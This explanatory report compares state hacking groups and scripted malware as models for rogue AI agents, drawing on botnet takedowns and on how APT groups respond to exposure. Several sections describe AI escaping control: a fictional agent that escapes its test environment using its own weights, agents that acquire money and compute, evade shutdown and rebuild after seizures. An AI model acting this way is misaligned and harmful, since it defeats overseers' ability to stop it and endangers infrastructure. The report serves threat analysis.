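# State hacking groups as a model for rogue AI agents, compared with scripted malware

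## What are state hacking groups, scripted malware and rogue AI agents?

State hacking groups are teams of people who break into computer networks for a government. Their members may be soldiers, intelligence officers, contractors, or criminals whose work the government tolerates. Scripted malware is malicious software that follows instructions fixed in advance and changes only when a person updates it. The best-known kind is the computer worm, which copies itself from machine to machine. A rogue AI agent is an AI system that takes actions to pursue goals and that no person directs or can reliably stop.

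People usually compare an AI that escapes control and runs on other people's machines to a worm or a botnet, which is a network of infected computers under one controller. State hacking groups are a less common comparison and possibly a closer one. A worm keeps doing the same thing after it is discovered, so defenders can stop it by patching the flaw it uses and deleting a known program. The same steps may close only one way in for a foreign intelligence service's hacking group, which will change its tools, find new machines to work from and try again, sometimes for years.

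### What makes a group advanced and persistent

Volt Typhoon, which the United States and its allies link to the Chinese state, is a current example of a state-backed group. In a joint advisory of February 2024, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*, American agencies reported that the group had kept its access to some victims' networks for at least five years. Its operators study an organisation at length before they break in, fit their methods to its systems, and keep working to maintain their access afterwards. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, October 2026) describes "Silent Train", a framework of hijacked devices that the group rotates rapidly and has used to enter hundreds of critical infrastructure networks. *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built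 another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the group built this network after an American crackdown, in a three-year operation that also included government and defence targets.

Security firms call a group of this kind an advanced persistent threat, or APT. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines the term in its glossary entry *advanced persistent threat*. "Advanced" means that the adversary has sophisticated expertise and significant resources, which let it attack a target by several routes, including physical access and deception as well as code. An advanced adversary can still use ordinary methods. Volt Typhoon, for example, relies heavily on valid accounts. "Persistent" means that the adversary pursues its objectives repeatedly over a long period, adapts to the defender's efforts to resist it, and is determined to keep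 up the level of interaction that its objectives require. The definition doesn't mention governments, so a criminal syndicate could meet it, as in principle could an AI agent with enough skill and resources.

One group often has many names. MITRE, an American non-profit that keeps a public catalogue of hacking groups, lists fourteen other names for APT29, the group behind the SolarWinds compromise, including Cozy Bear, The Dukes and Midnight Blizzard. The American and British governments attributed that compromise to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service in April 2021. A group gets several names because each security firm sees only the activity that reaches its own customers and sensors. SecurityWeek explains that when several research teams detect something new at about the same time, there is no published name to use, so each team chooses its own. The security firm CrowdStrike has worked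 with Microsoft to match more than 80 groups across their naming systems. Microsoft's *Announcing a new strategic collaboration to bring clarity to threat actor naming* says the aim is to provide a guide for translating between systems, not to create a single standard.

Secureworks' *Threat Groups*, a guide from another security firm, distinguishes a threat group, which is a cluster of observed activity, from a threat actor, which is the real people and organisations behind it. The two do not match one to one, because a subcontractor may take on a new contract and separate groups may share infrastructure. A team that replaced all its tools at once could therefore reappear in the records under a new name, with no further activity recorded under the old one. Any history of how groups respond to exposure depends on analysts recognising the same people when they reappear, so it will tend to miss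 the teams that changed most thoroughly.

### How an intrusion runs

Lockheed Martin, the American defence company, divides an intrusion into seven stages and calls the sequence the Cyber Kill Chain. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, use it to describe what an autonomous attacker would have to do. The stages are these:

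1. Reconnaissance: the intruder collects information about the target's systems and staff.
2. Weaponisation: the intruder prepares malicious code suited to a weakness there.
3. Delivery: the code reaches the target, for instance in an email.
4. Exploitation: the code runs, takes advantage of the weakness and gives the intruder a first foothold.
5. Installation: the intruder adds software that preserves the access.
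6. Command and control: the infected machine opens a channel to a command-and-control server, from which it takes orders.
7. Actions on objectives: the intruder steals data, disrupts operations or moves deeper into the network.

Real intrusions are less orderly. An intruder with a working password can log in and skip several stages, and one who moves between machines repeats others.

The technical steps of an intrusion can be quick. According to averages that security firms published in 2025, attackers move from the first compromised machine to a second in about 48 minutes, and confirmed data theft occurs about three days after entry. Whole campaigns take far longer. The SolarWinds operation, for example, lasted roughly nine to fifteen months. Attackers spend much of the additional time preparing, choosing among victims, waiting and dealing with setbacks.

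The three adversaries differ most in how they respond to setbacks. A defender may block an email, close an account, remove the attacker's software or, with help from police or a court, seize the command-and-control server. Someone then has to work out what went wrong and decide what to do about it, and whoever does this during an intrusion is the operator. In a state-backed group, the operator is a person, usually with colleagues and a budget. An AI agent could take that person's place. A worm has no operator after its author releases it.

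### What scripted malware can decide for itself

The Morris worm, the first to cause widespread disruption, appeared on 2 November 1988. Within 24 hours it had infected thousands of computers, about a tenth of all those then on the internet. Its author, the graduate student Robert Morris, had programmed it to check whether a machine already carried a copy, but to install another one time in seven whatever the answer, so that administrators could not defeat the worm by faking an infection. The ratio was far too high. Copies piled up on the same machines until they slowed to a halt, which brought the worm to everyone's attention. The program had no way to detect this or lower the ratio.

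Later malware checks for much more specific conditions. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged equipment in Iran's nuclear programme, carried a detailed description of its target industrial controllers and did damage only where it found a match. In a sense the program selected its target, but its developers had set the criteria beforehand. It also spread to unrelated computers in several other countries.

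Scripted malware can therefore make choices, but only those its authors foresaw. It can test what kind of machine it is on, wait for a date, work through a list, or try a second server when the first does not answer. Some of it changes its own appearance, also by a rule that a person supplied. It cannot devise a method its authors left out, work out why a connection failed, or weigh the value of one more victim against the risk of discovery. Once defenders can recognise everything in the script, the malware has nothing else to try until a person adds to it. Some botnets have come back after a takedown, but this may be because people rebuilt the network or had written a fallback in advance.

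The distinction between scripted malware and rogue AI agents is becoming less clear. Attackers have experimented with malware that calls an AI model to generate scripts while it runs. This malware can produce instructions that nobody wrote beforehand, though it may still depend on a person for its servers, model access and purpose.

### What a rogue AI agent is

By the definition above, autonomy alone does not make an agent rogue. An AI system that carries out nearly all of a spying operation on its own still belongs to the side that launched it, which can change its orders or turn it off. For example, American officials believe that intruders used an AI framework called ARTEX in recent breaches involving the CIA, the FBI and the Department of Agriculture. *China-Linked Hackers Suspected in AI-Assisted Breaches of Federal Agencies* (Bosch, 2026) reports that the suspects are hackers with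 links to China. If the officials are right, people used ARTEX as a tool, so it was not a rogue agent.

*Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, a 2026 Institute for AI Policy and Strategy report by Ee, Rosen and colleagues, describes a fictional rogue agent. In 2029 an American intelligence agency tests an AI system for long-term spying inside a sealed environment. The agency gives the system access to its own weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) so that it can practise setting up backup copies. The system escapes into the agency's classified network. Staff spend weeks removing it and believe they have succeeded. Months later an unknown intruder starts attacking cloud companies, and Western researchers blame the Chinese military until Chinese researchers report attacks on their own companies. This mistake is plausible because analysts identify intruders by their traces,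 and skilled software could leave much the same traces as a skilled team.

An AI agent could go rogue in several ways. It could be misaligned, meaning that its goals or behaviour depart from what its operator wanted. For example, an agent built to disrupt a military network might spread into civilian systems and shut down hospitals. An adversary could also hijack an agent, turning it against its owner by taking over its command channel or corrupting its memory or messages. A hijacked agent that obeys the hijacker is still under someone's control, so it becomes rogue only if the tampering leaves it beyond anyone's direction. Large numbers of agents could also set off failures in one another that no operator intended or can halt. Researchers disagree about how likely misalignment is to arise by itself in training, but experiments have already shown that adversaries can induce harmful behaviour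 in AI systems.

An operator may also give up control on purpose. Dubber and Lazar argue that states have reason to field autonomous cyber weapons before fully testing them. They also suggest that a small power might want a "cyber dead hand", a system that retaliates without human input if an enemy destroys the government or cuts it off from the network. Such an agent would start acting just as it lost the state behind it.

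Ee and colleagues use the term "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents" for AI systems that can conduct entire multi-stage cyber campaigns without meaningful human direction, at a level comparable to today's top criminal hacking groups or state-affiliated groups. Such agents need the offensive ability to get into well-defended networks and stay there for weeks or months. They also need operational abilities, including setting up infrastructure, obtaining computing power and money, coordinating many copies, and avoiding shutdown. An agent that is excellent at intrusion but cannot keep itself running does not meet the definition.

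The report treats these systems as both a new tool and a new threat actor. As a tool, the agent adds speed and labour to an existing adversary, which still has the motives and vulnerabilities of a state or a gang. As a threat actor, the agent has no owner for a government to sanction, bargain with or arrest. The report considers loss of control unlikely with early systems, because a rogue agent would have to support itself, hold to its own objectives and resist tampering all at once. It adds that the point at which agents become able to do this may be hard to foresee.

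### The five levels of operational capacity

To measure what is "comparable to a criminal group", this report uses five levels of operational capacity, each describing the most resources that one operation could draw on. RAND, an American research organisation, published the levels in 2024 to help AI companies judge how well to guard their models' weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same levels to the theft of AI research ideas.

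| Level | People | Time | Budget | Infrastructure and backing | Typical operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None beforehand | Hobbyists, untargeted attacks |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal infrastructure | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies; also insiders, who have fewer resources but more access |
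| OC4 | 100, from several professions | One year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover and other state resources | Many leading state-backed groups |
| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Several years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure built over decades, legal cover and other state resources | The few top priorities of the most capable states |

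RAND presents the levels as thresholds on a continuum, and each includes everything below it. They apply to individual operations, so a capable group may run only an OC2 operation against a target that matters little to it. The budgets also understate the resources available for a state's operation, because a state can reuse tools and infrastructure it has already paid for many times. Its next intrusion therefore costs much less than the first. The most capable countries can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

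Ee and colleagues set their threshold for a highly autonomous, cyber-capable agent at OC3, the level of work that ten experienced hackers could do in several months with up to $1 million. The scale includes legal cover and other state resources only at OC4, so an agent could meet the threshold without matching the resources of a typical state-backed group. Software can most easily supply the labour, because one agent can run as many copies if there are machines to run them on. The money, infrastructure and legal cover have to come from elsewhere.

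### The claim and the evidence that would test it

The case for using state-backed groups as the model rests on two claims, that an adaptive agent would respond to disruption as such a group does and that it would do so without a state's money and protection. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, an agent might adapt inventively for a week after its discovery and then have no computers left to run on. The comparison would then help defenders at the start of an incident but mislead them later.

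The strongest evidence that rogue AI agents adapt as state hacking groups do would be an agent that repeatedly lost an account, tool or server and, without human help, found a substitute that nobody had prepared for it. Real incidents should count for more than laboratory tests, in which the designers choose the obstacles. Agents that stalled, repeated a failed step or waited for a person to rescue them would count against the claim. It would also be weaker if the hacking groups themselves turned out to recover mainly because managers assign new staff and buy new tools. A return after a takedown proves little, because botnets have done that too. It matters more whether the adversary changed in response and who made the change.

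The historical record also over-represents groups that were caught, since most attacks by highly resourced states never become public, according to experts who spoke to RAND. The most careful groups may handle exposure better than the record suggests, or they may have had less practice at it.

Whether an agent could manage without a state depends largely on what hackers need to keep operating. Dubber and Lazar stress that software, unlike a tank or a drone, can replicate and strike without fuel, ammunition or maintenance. That is true of the code, but it has to run on computers that somebody pays for or fails to guard, and Ee and colleagues count acquiring computing power and money among the core tasks of an independent agent. Criminal groups that lasted for years with no government paying or sheltering them would be evidence that an agent could manage without a state. Agents that obtained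 their own money and machines, and replaced them after losing them, would be more direct evidence. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has argued that rogue copies of a model might sustain themselves in this way.

Counterevidence would include hacking groups that broke up when they lost their pay, their suppliers or their safe haven (a country whose government will not arrest or extradite them), and AI agents that failed an identity check or could not keep paying for a server. A safe haven may matter less to an AI than to a person, since no court can imprison an AI, but police in the country where its machines are located can seize them.

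## Does malware recover when its operators are cut off?

Some botnets return within weeks of a takedown, while others never do anything new again. The difference could be due to the code or the people behind it.

Conficker and WannaCry kept spreading or running with nobody controlling them. Enough of the people behind TrickBot, Emotet and Lumma stayed free to bring the malware back. The suspected leader of GameOver Zeus also stayed free, but the botnet did not recover.

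### Malware with nobody steering it

The operators of Conficker, a Windows worm that appeared in November 2008, were active for its first five months. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) describes a contest between them and the Conficker Working Group, a coalition of companies, internet registries and researchers. Infected machines checked 250 new domain names each day for instructions, and the coalition tried to register or block every one before the operators could use it. It failed twice in March 2009, which let the operators reach part of the botnet and install a version that used 50,000 names a day and could pass updates directly between infected machines. On 9 April they added a program that sold fake antivirus software.

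Conficker stopped changing after its operators lost control of the botnet and abandoned it, yet nearly a million machines still carried the worm six years later. Those machines kept contacting servers for instructions, and servers run by defenders logged the requests. National clean-up centres made no visible difference to the number of infected machines, so neglect by computer owners probably contributed a good deal to the worm's persistence. Conficker is a useful case because the same program ran first with operators and then without them, and it changed only while they controlled it.

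*Report Details Why the Conficker Botnet Was Abandoned* (Bekker, 2019) summarises the journalist Mark Bowden's view that Conficker's creators abandoned the worm because it grew so fast and drew so much attention that it became "too hot to use". Most experts now believe that the creators were Ukrainian criminals. Arrests do not explain why they left, since police arrested several people linked to the fake antivirus business only in 2011.

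WannaCry was a worm that carried ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment. On 12 May 2017 it hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to *Investigation* (2017) by Britain's National Audit Office. Before doing any damage, the program checked whether a certain web domain was live and stopped if it was. Researchers registered the domain that evening, which turned the check into a kill switch. As far as Sophos could establish in *The WannaCry hangover* (2019), somebody updated and re-released the worm only twice in the following days. Both versions had new kill-switch domains, and researchers stopped them in the same way.

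Later copies of WannaCry bypassed its kill switch, apparently because somebody had edited the finished program by hand, probably without access to the original source code. Mackenzie (2019), in *WannaCry Aftershock*, found 12,481 different versions of the file in detections from the last three months of 2018. He obtained 2,725 of them, and all of these bypassed the kill switch. They also all had a corrupt ransomware component, and none of those he ran locked any files. The most common version dated from two days after the outbreak. One of Mackenzie's colleagues suggested to SearchSecurity that much of the remaining variety may be damage from incomplete copying, though he had not seen this happen. The unaltered worm was still stopping at the kill switch two years later. One of the researchers who registered the kill-switch domain said that it had prevented about 60 million activations in June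 2019 alone.

### Malware whose operators rebuilt it

TrickBot was a criminal botnet of more than 1 million computers, according to Bajak (2020), in *Microsoft tries to take down a global criminal botnet*. Its operators used it to rob bank accounts and spread ransomware. Microsoft announced a takedown under a court order on 12 October 2020. Six days later, the company and its partners had disabled 120 of the 128 servers they had identified, according to Microsoft's *An update on disruption of Trickbot* (2020). The operators had tried to bring 59 of these online after the takedown began. They also turned to a competing gang to deliver their malware, and Microsoft concluded that they were putting rebuilding ahead of new attacks.

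TrickBot had new servers within days and was attacking again after a few weeks, according to The Record's *TrickBot gang shuts down botnet after months of inactivity* (2022). American authorities charged and detained two of its programmers in 2021 but did not reach its leaders. By the middle of that year, the gang was expanding through two new distribution partners (Villadsen and Hammond, 2021, *Trickbot rising*). The gang itself shut TrickBot down in February 2022. By then, security products could detect the ageing code, and the ransomware gang Conti had recruited several of TrickBot's top members. The developers then worked on a replacement.

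Emotet's recovery is harder to explain by what defenders missed. Its operators sold other criminals access to infected computers. According to Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021), authorities from eight countries took over its network of several hundred servers from the inside on 27 January 2021 and redirected victims' machines to servers the authorities controlled. OCCRP's *Europol* (2021) reports that Ukrainian police identified two people involved with Emotet, and Desai's *Return of Emotet malware* (2021) says the operation led to some arrests. ASIS's *Global Law Enforcement Effort Takes Down EMOTET* (2021) quotes a participant in the takedown as saying that investigators had found and taken all the backups. In April, German police used the captured network to uninstall Emotet from infected machines.

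The security blog cyber.wtf (2021) reported that TrickBot was delivering a newly built version of Emotet on 14 November 2021. Immunity's *Emotet Malware Is Back* (2021) describes a botnet being rebuilt from scratch on TrickBot's infrastructure. Vitali Kremez, who ran the security firm AdvIntel, credited the revival to the Conti gang. The police had removed the servers, the backups and the infections, but other criminals still had a working network and a use for Emotet. Its original operators may not have been the ones who revived it, so code can outlast its first operators if someone else takes it over.

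Lumma steals passwords and files, and its developers rent it out. Microsoft's *Disrupting Lumma Stealer* (2025) reports more than 394,000 infected Windows computers in the two months before the takedown of May 2025. Microsoft seized or blocked about 2,300 domains, and the US Justice Department seized the central command structure. However, the main server was in a country beyond the reach of the police. According to the developer's account, relayed in Trend Micro's *Back to Business* (2025), the authorities twice wiped its disks remotely, including the backups, and his team then restored access. Recorded Future (2025) found that the group rebuilt infrastructure within days. By July it was targeting about as many accounts as before. It had also moved much of its hosting away from the American company Cloudflare, partly to Russian data centres that may be slower to answer police requests.

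That autumn, somebody published the identities of Lumma's alleged core members. According to Trend Micro's *Increase in Lumma Stealer Activity Coincides with Use of Adaptive Browser Fingerprinting* (2025), the seizure in May had coincided with only a slight dip in the number of targeted accounts, but the exposure led to a marked decline, and many customers left for rival services. When activity rose again in late October, new copies of the malware still listed domains that Microsoft controlled, which the operators had previously been much more careful to replace. Exposing the alleged members seems to have hurt Lumma more than seizing its servers did, although some of the decline may reflect customers who feared for themselves.

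### A botnet that did not return

GameOver Zeus, a botnet that stole banking passwords, had unusually resilient code. Its infected machines relayed commands and stolen data through a peer-to-peer network, which hid the operators' servers. Sandee (2015), in *GameOver ZeuS*, reports that the botnet ran for nearly three years with only minor interruptions and averaged around 200,000 active infections. But it still depended on its author, known as Slavik, for updates. These required a private cryptographic key, and he issued them himself. When security researchers attacked the network, the group usually blocked the attack fairly quickly and then changed the software to prevent a repeat.

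Police and security companies took over Gameover Zeus's peer-to-peer network in late May 2014. The Justice Department's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware* estimated that the botnet had infected 500,000 to 1 million computers and caused more than $100 million in losses. It also announced charges against Evgeniy Bogachev, a Russian it linked to the name Slavik. By July, all or nearly all of the active infected machines were communicating only with a court-approved substitute server, according to the department's *Department of Justice Provides Update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker Disruption*.

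Bogachev remained free, and researchers told Krebs on Security (2014) that they were surprised the operators had not fought back. A small revival began on 10 July. Analysts counted 12,353 internet addresses in the new botnet that month, according to Security Affairs. The new version had no peer-to-peer network and soon disappeared. Sandee thinks the malware's author was probably giving away his source code to create a distraction.

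GameOver Zeus therefore disproves any simple rule that a botnet returns if its operators stay free, although the group behind it may have recovered. Secureworks' *Evolution of the GOLD EVERGREEN Threat Group* notes that a new banking trojan, Dyre, appeared two weeks after the takedown and another, Dridex, in July. The firm judges that the same group split its work across both to reduce the risk from another takedown. If so, the group abandoned the old botnet and was working again within weeks. Dyre was probably in development before the takedown, since two weeks is a short time to write a banking trojan. Timing, shared tools and similar ways of moving stolen money suggest a link between the groups but don't prove it. Dyre went quiet in November 2015, the month Russian authorities reportedly arrested some of its operators.

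| Malware | Defenders' action | Reported size | What they took or blocked | Arrests | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker | From early 2009 | Over 10 million computers | Domains that carried orders | Several people linked to fake antivirus sales, 2011 | None after April 2009 |
| WannaCry | 12 May 2017 | Over 200,000 computers | One kill-switch domain | None known | Two re-releases within days, both stopped |
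| TrickBot | October 2020 | Over 1 million computers | 120 of 128 known servers | Two programmers | Servers in days, attacks in weeks |
| Emotet | 27 January 2021 | Several hundred servers | The server network and its backups | Some participants | Nine and a half months |
| Lumma | May 2025 | 394,000 computers in two months | About 2,300 domains and the command structure | None reported | Servers in days, usual activity by July |
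| GameOver Zeus | Late May 2014 | 500,000 to 1 million computers | The peer-to-peer network | None at the takedown; leader charged | Small revival after about five weeks, then none |

The sizes are only a rough guide because the sources counted differently. Asghari and colleagues note that a count of internet addresses can be wrong by a factor of ten within days.

### Could something other than people explain the difference?

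In all six cases the code persisted on machines and kept requesting orders, and in some it kept spreading. People supplied nearly everything that looks like recovery, including new servers, hosts, versions and partners. The claim that malware returns when its operators are free and willing is partly circular, because the best evidence that they were willing is that they came back. Conficker and Lumma are therefore more informative than the others, because in each the people's involvement changed while the malware stayed largely the same, and the malware's success changed with their involvement.

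Profit is one rival explanation for why operators rebuild malware. Vumetric's *European Authorities Disrupt Emotet* (2021) cites Britain's National Crime Agency, which found that Emotet's operators moved $10.5 million through a single currency platform in two years and spent almost $500,000 on infrastructure. Those margins made the business worth rebuilding, but GameOver Zeus was lucrative too, and its operators abandoned it. Profit helps explain why people make the effort, and whether they revive an old tool or switch to a new one.

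Spare servers explain less. Emotet came back after the police had taken its backups, and it did so on another gang's machines.

Incomplete seizures are a more serious rival explanation. TrickBot and Lumma recovered fastest. SecurityWeek reported that the TrickBot operation at first isolated only a relatively small share of the infected machines, and the police could not physically take Lumma's main server. Emotet, which lost far more, needed most of a year to recover, and GameOver Zeus never regained its scale. How long recovery takes therefore seems to depend heavily on how thorough the takedown is. But a gap in the defences helps malware recover only if somebody exploits it. The Conficker coalition's two mistakes mattered because the worm's authors were still at work in March 2009.

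### What an AI agent would have to do for itself

If malware recovers because people rebuild it, an AI agent differs in an important way, because it could do the rebuilding itself. Some of that work is technical, and speed helps. Microsoft and its partners found and disabled some of TrickBot's new servers in under three hours, and one hosting company acted within six minutes of a warning. An agent that could set up replacements faster than that would be much harder to shut down. Other parts of the work depended on money and relationships. TrickBot's operators needed a competing gang to distribute their malware, and Emotet needed TrickBot to distribute its own.

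Unlike these criminals, an AI agent might also be running on the machines that the authorities seize. Slavik and Lumma's developer were outside the networks that the authorities attacked, so they could lose every server and still start again, as could the staff of a state-backed group. If the agent was on the seized machines, a complete takedown would remove the operator along with the infrastructure, which no takedown in these six cases did. But if defenders missed one machine with a working copy of the agent, that copy could rebuild the network, whereas a leftover Conficker infection could only keep checking for instructions.

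## What do state hacking groups do after they are exposed?

State-backed groups usually resume operations after defenders expose them, often within weeks. Their staff work in offices that foreign police cannot enter, so the groups lose tools and infrastructure to a public report or a takedown, but rarely people. How quickly they resume depends on how hard the tools and infrastructure are to replace and whether the group had replacements ready.

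### The Pyramid of Pain

*The Pyramid of Pain* (2013), by the security analyst David Bianco, ranks the indicators defenders use to recognise an intruder according to how hard they are for the intruder to replace. The table lists them from easiest to hardest to replace.

| Level | What defenders recognise | What the intruder must do once they block it |
|---|---|---|
| File fingerprints | A value computed from the whole of a file | Almost nothing, since any change to the file produces a new value |
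| Internet addresses | The machine a connection comes from | Move to another address, with very little effort |
| Domain names | The name of a server | Register, pay for and host a new name, which may take a day or two to work everywhere |
| Network and host artefacts | Distinctive traces in traffic or on an infected machine | Work out what gave the tool away, then adjust it |
| Tools | A program, even in altered versions | Find or write another and learn to use it |
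| Tactics, techniques and procedures | The way the intruder works | Learn new behaviour |

Security firms publish indicators of compromise, which are traces of an attack that others can search for. The most common are file fingerprints, IP addresses and domain names. Bianco complained that defenders were circulating one Chinese group's domain names but paying little attention to descriptions of more than 40 of its tools, even though losing the tools would have hurt the group more. He argued that an adversary who lost many of its methods at once would have to give up or start over.

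The pyramid is Bianco's judgement as a practitioner, and he offered no measurements. It also assumes that an intruder starts work on a replacement, or "retools", only after losing the original, but several groups prepare earlier.

### APT1

Bianco wrote his post because of APT1, a Chinese military unit that stole business secrets from English-speaking companies. On 18 February 2013, the American security firm Mandiant published a report that tied the group to Unit 61398 of the People's Liberation Army. The firm released more than 3,000 indicators, described over 40 families of malware and identified three of the people involved, exposing the group at every level of the pyramid at once.

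The operators reacted the next day. According to Essner's *Cyber Defense in a Post APT 1 World* (2014), they took domains out of use, changed registration records, removed tools from victims' machines and installed new backdoors (hidden ways back into a network). Mandiant saw no further intrusions until 25 March. Activity returned to its earlier level on 22 July. Columbia SIPA's *The Impact of Information Disclosures on APT Operations* (2020), a study by nine graduate students, puts this at 153 days after the report, while SiliconANGLE's *China’s APT groups can’t stop hacking US* (2014) puts it at 160 days.

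Chinese New Year may explain some of that lull. Visi Stark, the lead author of Mandiant's report, told Zetter in *How the Infamous APT-1 Report Exposing China’s PLA Hackers Came to Be* that he had wanted it to appear during the holiday, partly to see who would be called back to work. But Mandiant compared the group's activity with the three previous years, which should remove most of the seasonal effect, and a slow start after a holiday would not explain five months of reduced activity.

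APT1 replaced only the infrastructure that Mandiant had published and left the rest in place, according to The Diplomat's *China Expands Cyber Spying* (2014). Three months after Mandiant's report, the firm found that the group had dropped the vast majority of the exposed infrastructure and was moving to new tools. But its way of working had changed little. SecurityWeek's *China’s APT1 Still Operating Same Modus Operandi* reports that another security firm, Cyber Squared, concluded after two months that the group was still using familiar tactics. In March 2014 researchers caught it using domains that had been public for up to three years, which still work against any organisation that has not blocked them.

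Targets gained a respite. Lockheed Martin, for example, reported an immediate fall in malicious activity against its networks. But when APT1 returned, it attacked many of the companies it had broken into before, according to Help Net Security's *APT1 is back, attacks many of the initial U.S. corporate targets*.

It is less clear whether other Chinese groups also paused. According to SecurityWeek's *China's APT1 Changing Tactics, Rebuilding*, Mandiant said in May 2013 it had seen no significant change in the operations of the more than 20 others it knew of. A year later Essner, who worked for the same company, wrote that all the suspected Chinese groups had acted in coordination after Mandiant's report. Stark also understood that the military had ordered a general halt to hacking. If so, the length of APT1's silence partly reflects a political decision, and the group could have returned sooner.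 The later accounts may draw on better data, but some caution is warranted because Essner also used the coordinated reaction as proof that Mandiant had blamed the right people.

All recognisable APT1 activity stopped after the United States indicted five of the group's members in May 2014. Stark is fairly certain that the Chinese army moved people and tools to a less conspicuous unit. The Columbia SIPA team also thinks the hackers were more likely reassigned than dismissed, but it lists other possible reasons for the decline in Chinese hacking in those years, including a reorganisation of the army's hacking units and a campaign against corruption.

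### APT12

APT12, another group with suspected links to the Chinese military, was exposed twice in 18 months. In late January 2013, the *New York Times* revealed that the group had been inside the newspaper's network for four months. APT12 paused for one to two months and took about five months to return to its normal pace. By the middle of that summer, its activity was well above its 2011 and 2012 average, according to *The Diplomat*.

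About four months after the New York Times published its story, the security firm FireEye found new versions of two malware families that had not changed since 2011. FireEye could not be sure that the publicity caused the changes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malware Used Against NYT Evolves and Returns* quotes the firm comparing retooling by a large group to "turning a battleship", because the group must recode malware, update infrastructure and possibly retrain its workers.

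The second exposure came on 6 June 2014, when the security firm Arbor Networks published a detailed account of a single tool, a backdoor that FireEye calls RIPTIDE and that APT12 had been using since at least 2012. FireEye next detected the group eleven weeks later, on 24 August, when APT12 sent a malicious email to a Taiwanese ministry. *Darwin's Favorite APT Group*, FireEye's analysis in Australian Security Magazine, describes a modified backdoor that existing detection rules for RIPTIDE no longer caught. It had a different pattern of web traffic and a new location on the victim's disk.

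The following day, an attack on a Japanese company used WATERSPOUT, a backdoor that FireEye had never seen before. FireEye suspected that APT12 had adjusted the old tool as a stopgap while it built WATERSPOUT, though it had no firm proof that the same people were behind both. The group still sent emails with Word documents that exploited a flaw from 2012, and still targeted organisations in Taiwan and probably Japan. In Bianco's terms, it changed its artefacts and perhaps its tools but kept its methods.

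### The Dukes

The Dukes, or APT29, recovered faster because they usually had a new tool ready before anyone described the current one. In September 2015, the Finnish security firm F-Secure published a history of the group that traced its malware back to 2008. The Columbia SIPA team used that history to compare when the group changed tools with when companies exposed them.

In July 2014, security firms described two of the Dukes' malware families, which was the group's first major exposure. The Dukes altered the code so that security products no longer detected it, which took three weeks according to one passage of the study and 26 days according to another. Meanwhile, the group continued its other campaigns and, also in July, began a large operation with a different toolset, so its targets gained little or no respite.

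The Dukes also kept using some tools after exposure. They were still using SeaDuke against the US Democratic National Committee after Symantec published details of the tool in August 2015. Either they cared more about finishing the job than about staying hidden, or too few defenders had acted on the reports to make the tool ineffective. The group paused after F-Secure published its history of them, but several campaigns were ending at about that time and, according to the study, the report was probably not the reason.

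The group also watched for signs of discovery before anyone published about it. It emailed malware on 7 July 2015, and the next day somebody submitted the malware to VirusTotal, a shared scanning service. *Hide and Seek*, a conference talk by FireEye analysts Dennesen and Siedlarz, reports that by 14 July the group had deleted the files from the server that delivered them.

### COLDRIVER, Volt Typhoon and the effect of seizures

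Seizing a hacking group's domains stops it from using them against anyone, whereas publishing technical signs of its attacks helps only the defenders who use them. COLDRIVER, a Russian group that Microsoft calls Star Blizzard, has faced both. It steals passwords and correspondence from officials, researchers and campaigners. In October 2024 Microsoft and the US Justice Department seized more than 100 of its domains, and by January 2025 they had taken down over 180. Microsoft reported that the group quickly moved to new domains. In mid-November the group also began trying to get into targets' WhatsApp accounts, the first time Microsoft had seen it change its usual way of gaining access to victims.

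Google published an analysis of LOSTKEYS, COLDRIVER's file-stealing malware, in May 2025. Five days later, the group was using new malware. By October, Google had not seen LOSTKEYS again, and it reported that COLDRIVER was using the replacements more aggressively than any of its earlier malware. The group still used the same kind of lure, a fake CAPTCHA page. Google did not know how long the new malware had been in development, but the five-day gap suggests that at least part of it already existed. The group seems to have worked in a hurry, because one of the replacements was a clumsy backdoor that it abandoned within weeks for a better one.

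In January 2024 the FBI announced that, under a court order, it had removed malware from a botnet of hundreds of American home and office routers. Volt Typhoon had used the botnet to disguise where its connections came from. The operation did not by itself remove the group from any network it had already entered. Many of the routers were old Cisco and Netgear models that no longer received security updates, and restarting one undid part of the FBI's protection. In November 2024 the security firm SecurityScorecard reported that the group was rebuilding the botnet on the same kinds of router. The group also built another network, Silent Train, after the American crackdown, according to DiMolfetta's 2026 report.

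In February 2026 Google tried to disrupt UNC2814, a group with suspected links to China that had reached 53 victims in 42 countries. Google simultaneously disabled all the infrastructure it had identified, closed the accounts through which the group sent orders to infected machines, and published indicators for servers active since at least 2023. To resume at the same scale, the group would have to replace years of accumulated infrastructure and a backdoor that defenders could now recognise.

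### Four kinds of response

In studies that compare groups, exposed groups responded in four broad ways: they carried on unchanged, swapped tools, went quiet, or disbanded and regrouped elsewhere. A group may combine these responses, as APT1 did when it went quiet, changed its tools and eventually disappeared into other units. The table adds cases from the Columbia SIPA study of eight groups and from Dennesen and Siedlarz.

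| Group | What happened to it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| APT33 (Iran) | Several detailed company reports | Carried on, with no pauses that clearly matched the reports |
| Lazarus (North Korea) | Company reports and a 2018 indictment | Carried on |
| APT3 (China) | FireEye blog post, 23 June 2015 | New emails, files and servers within a day |
| APT17 (China) | Joint action by security firms against its main tools, October 2014 | One tool vanished, while others continued |
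| APT10 (China) | Report on its attacks through IT service companies, April 2017 | Seven to ten weeks of disruption, then new tools |
| APT34 (Iran) | Leak of a large amount of data, including members' identities | Eight to ten weeks of silence |
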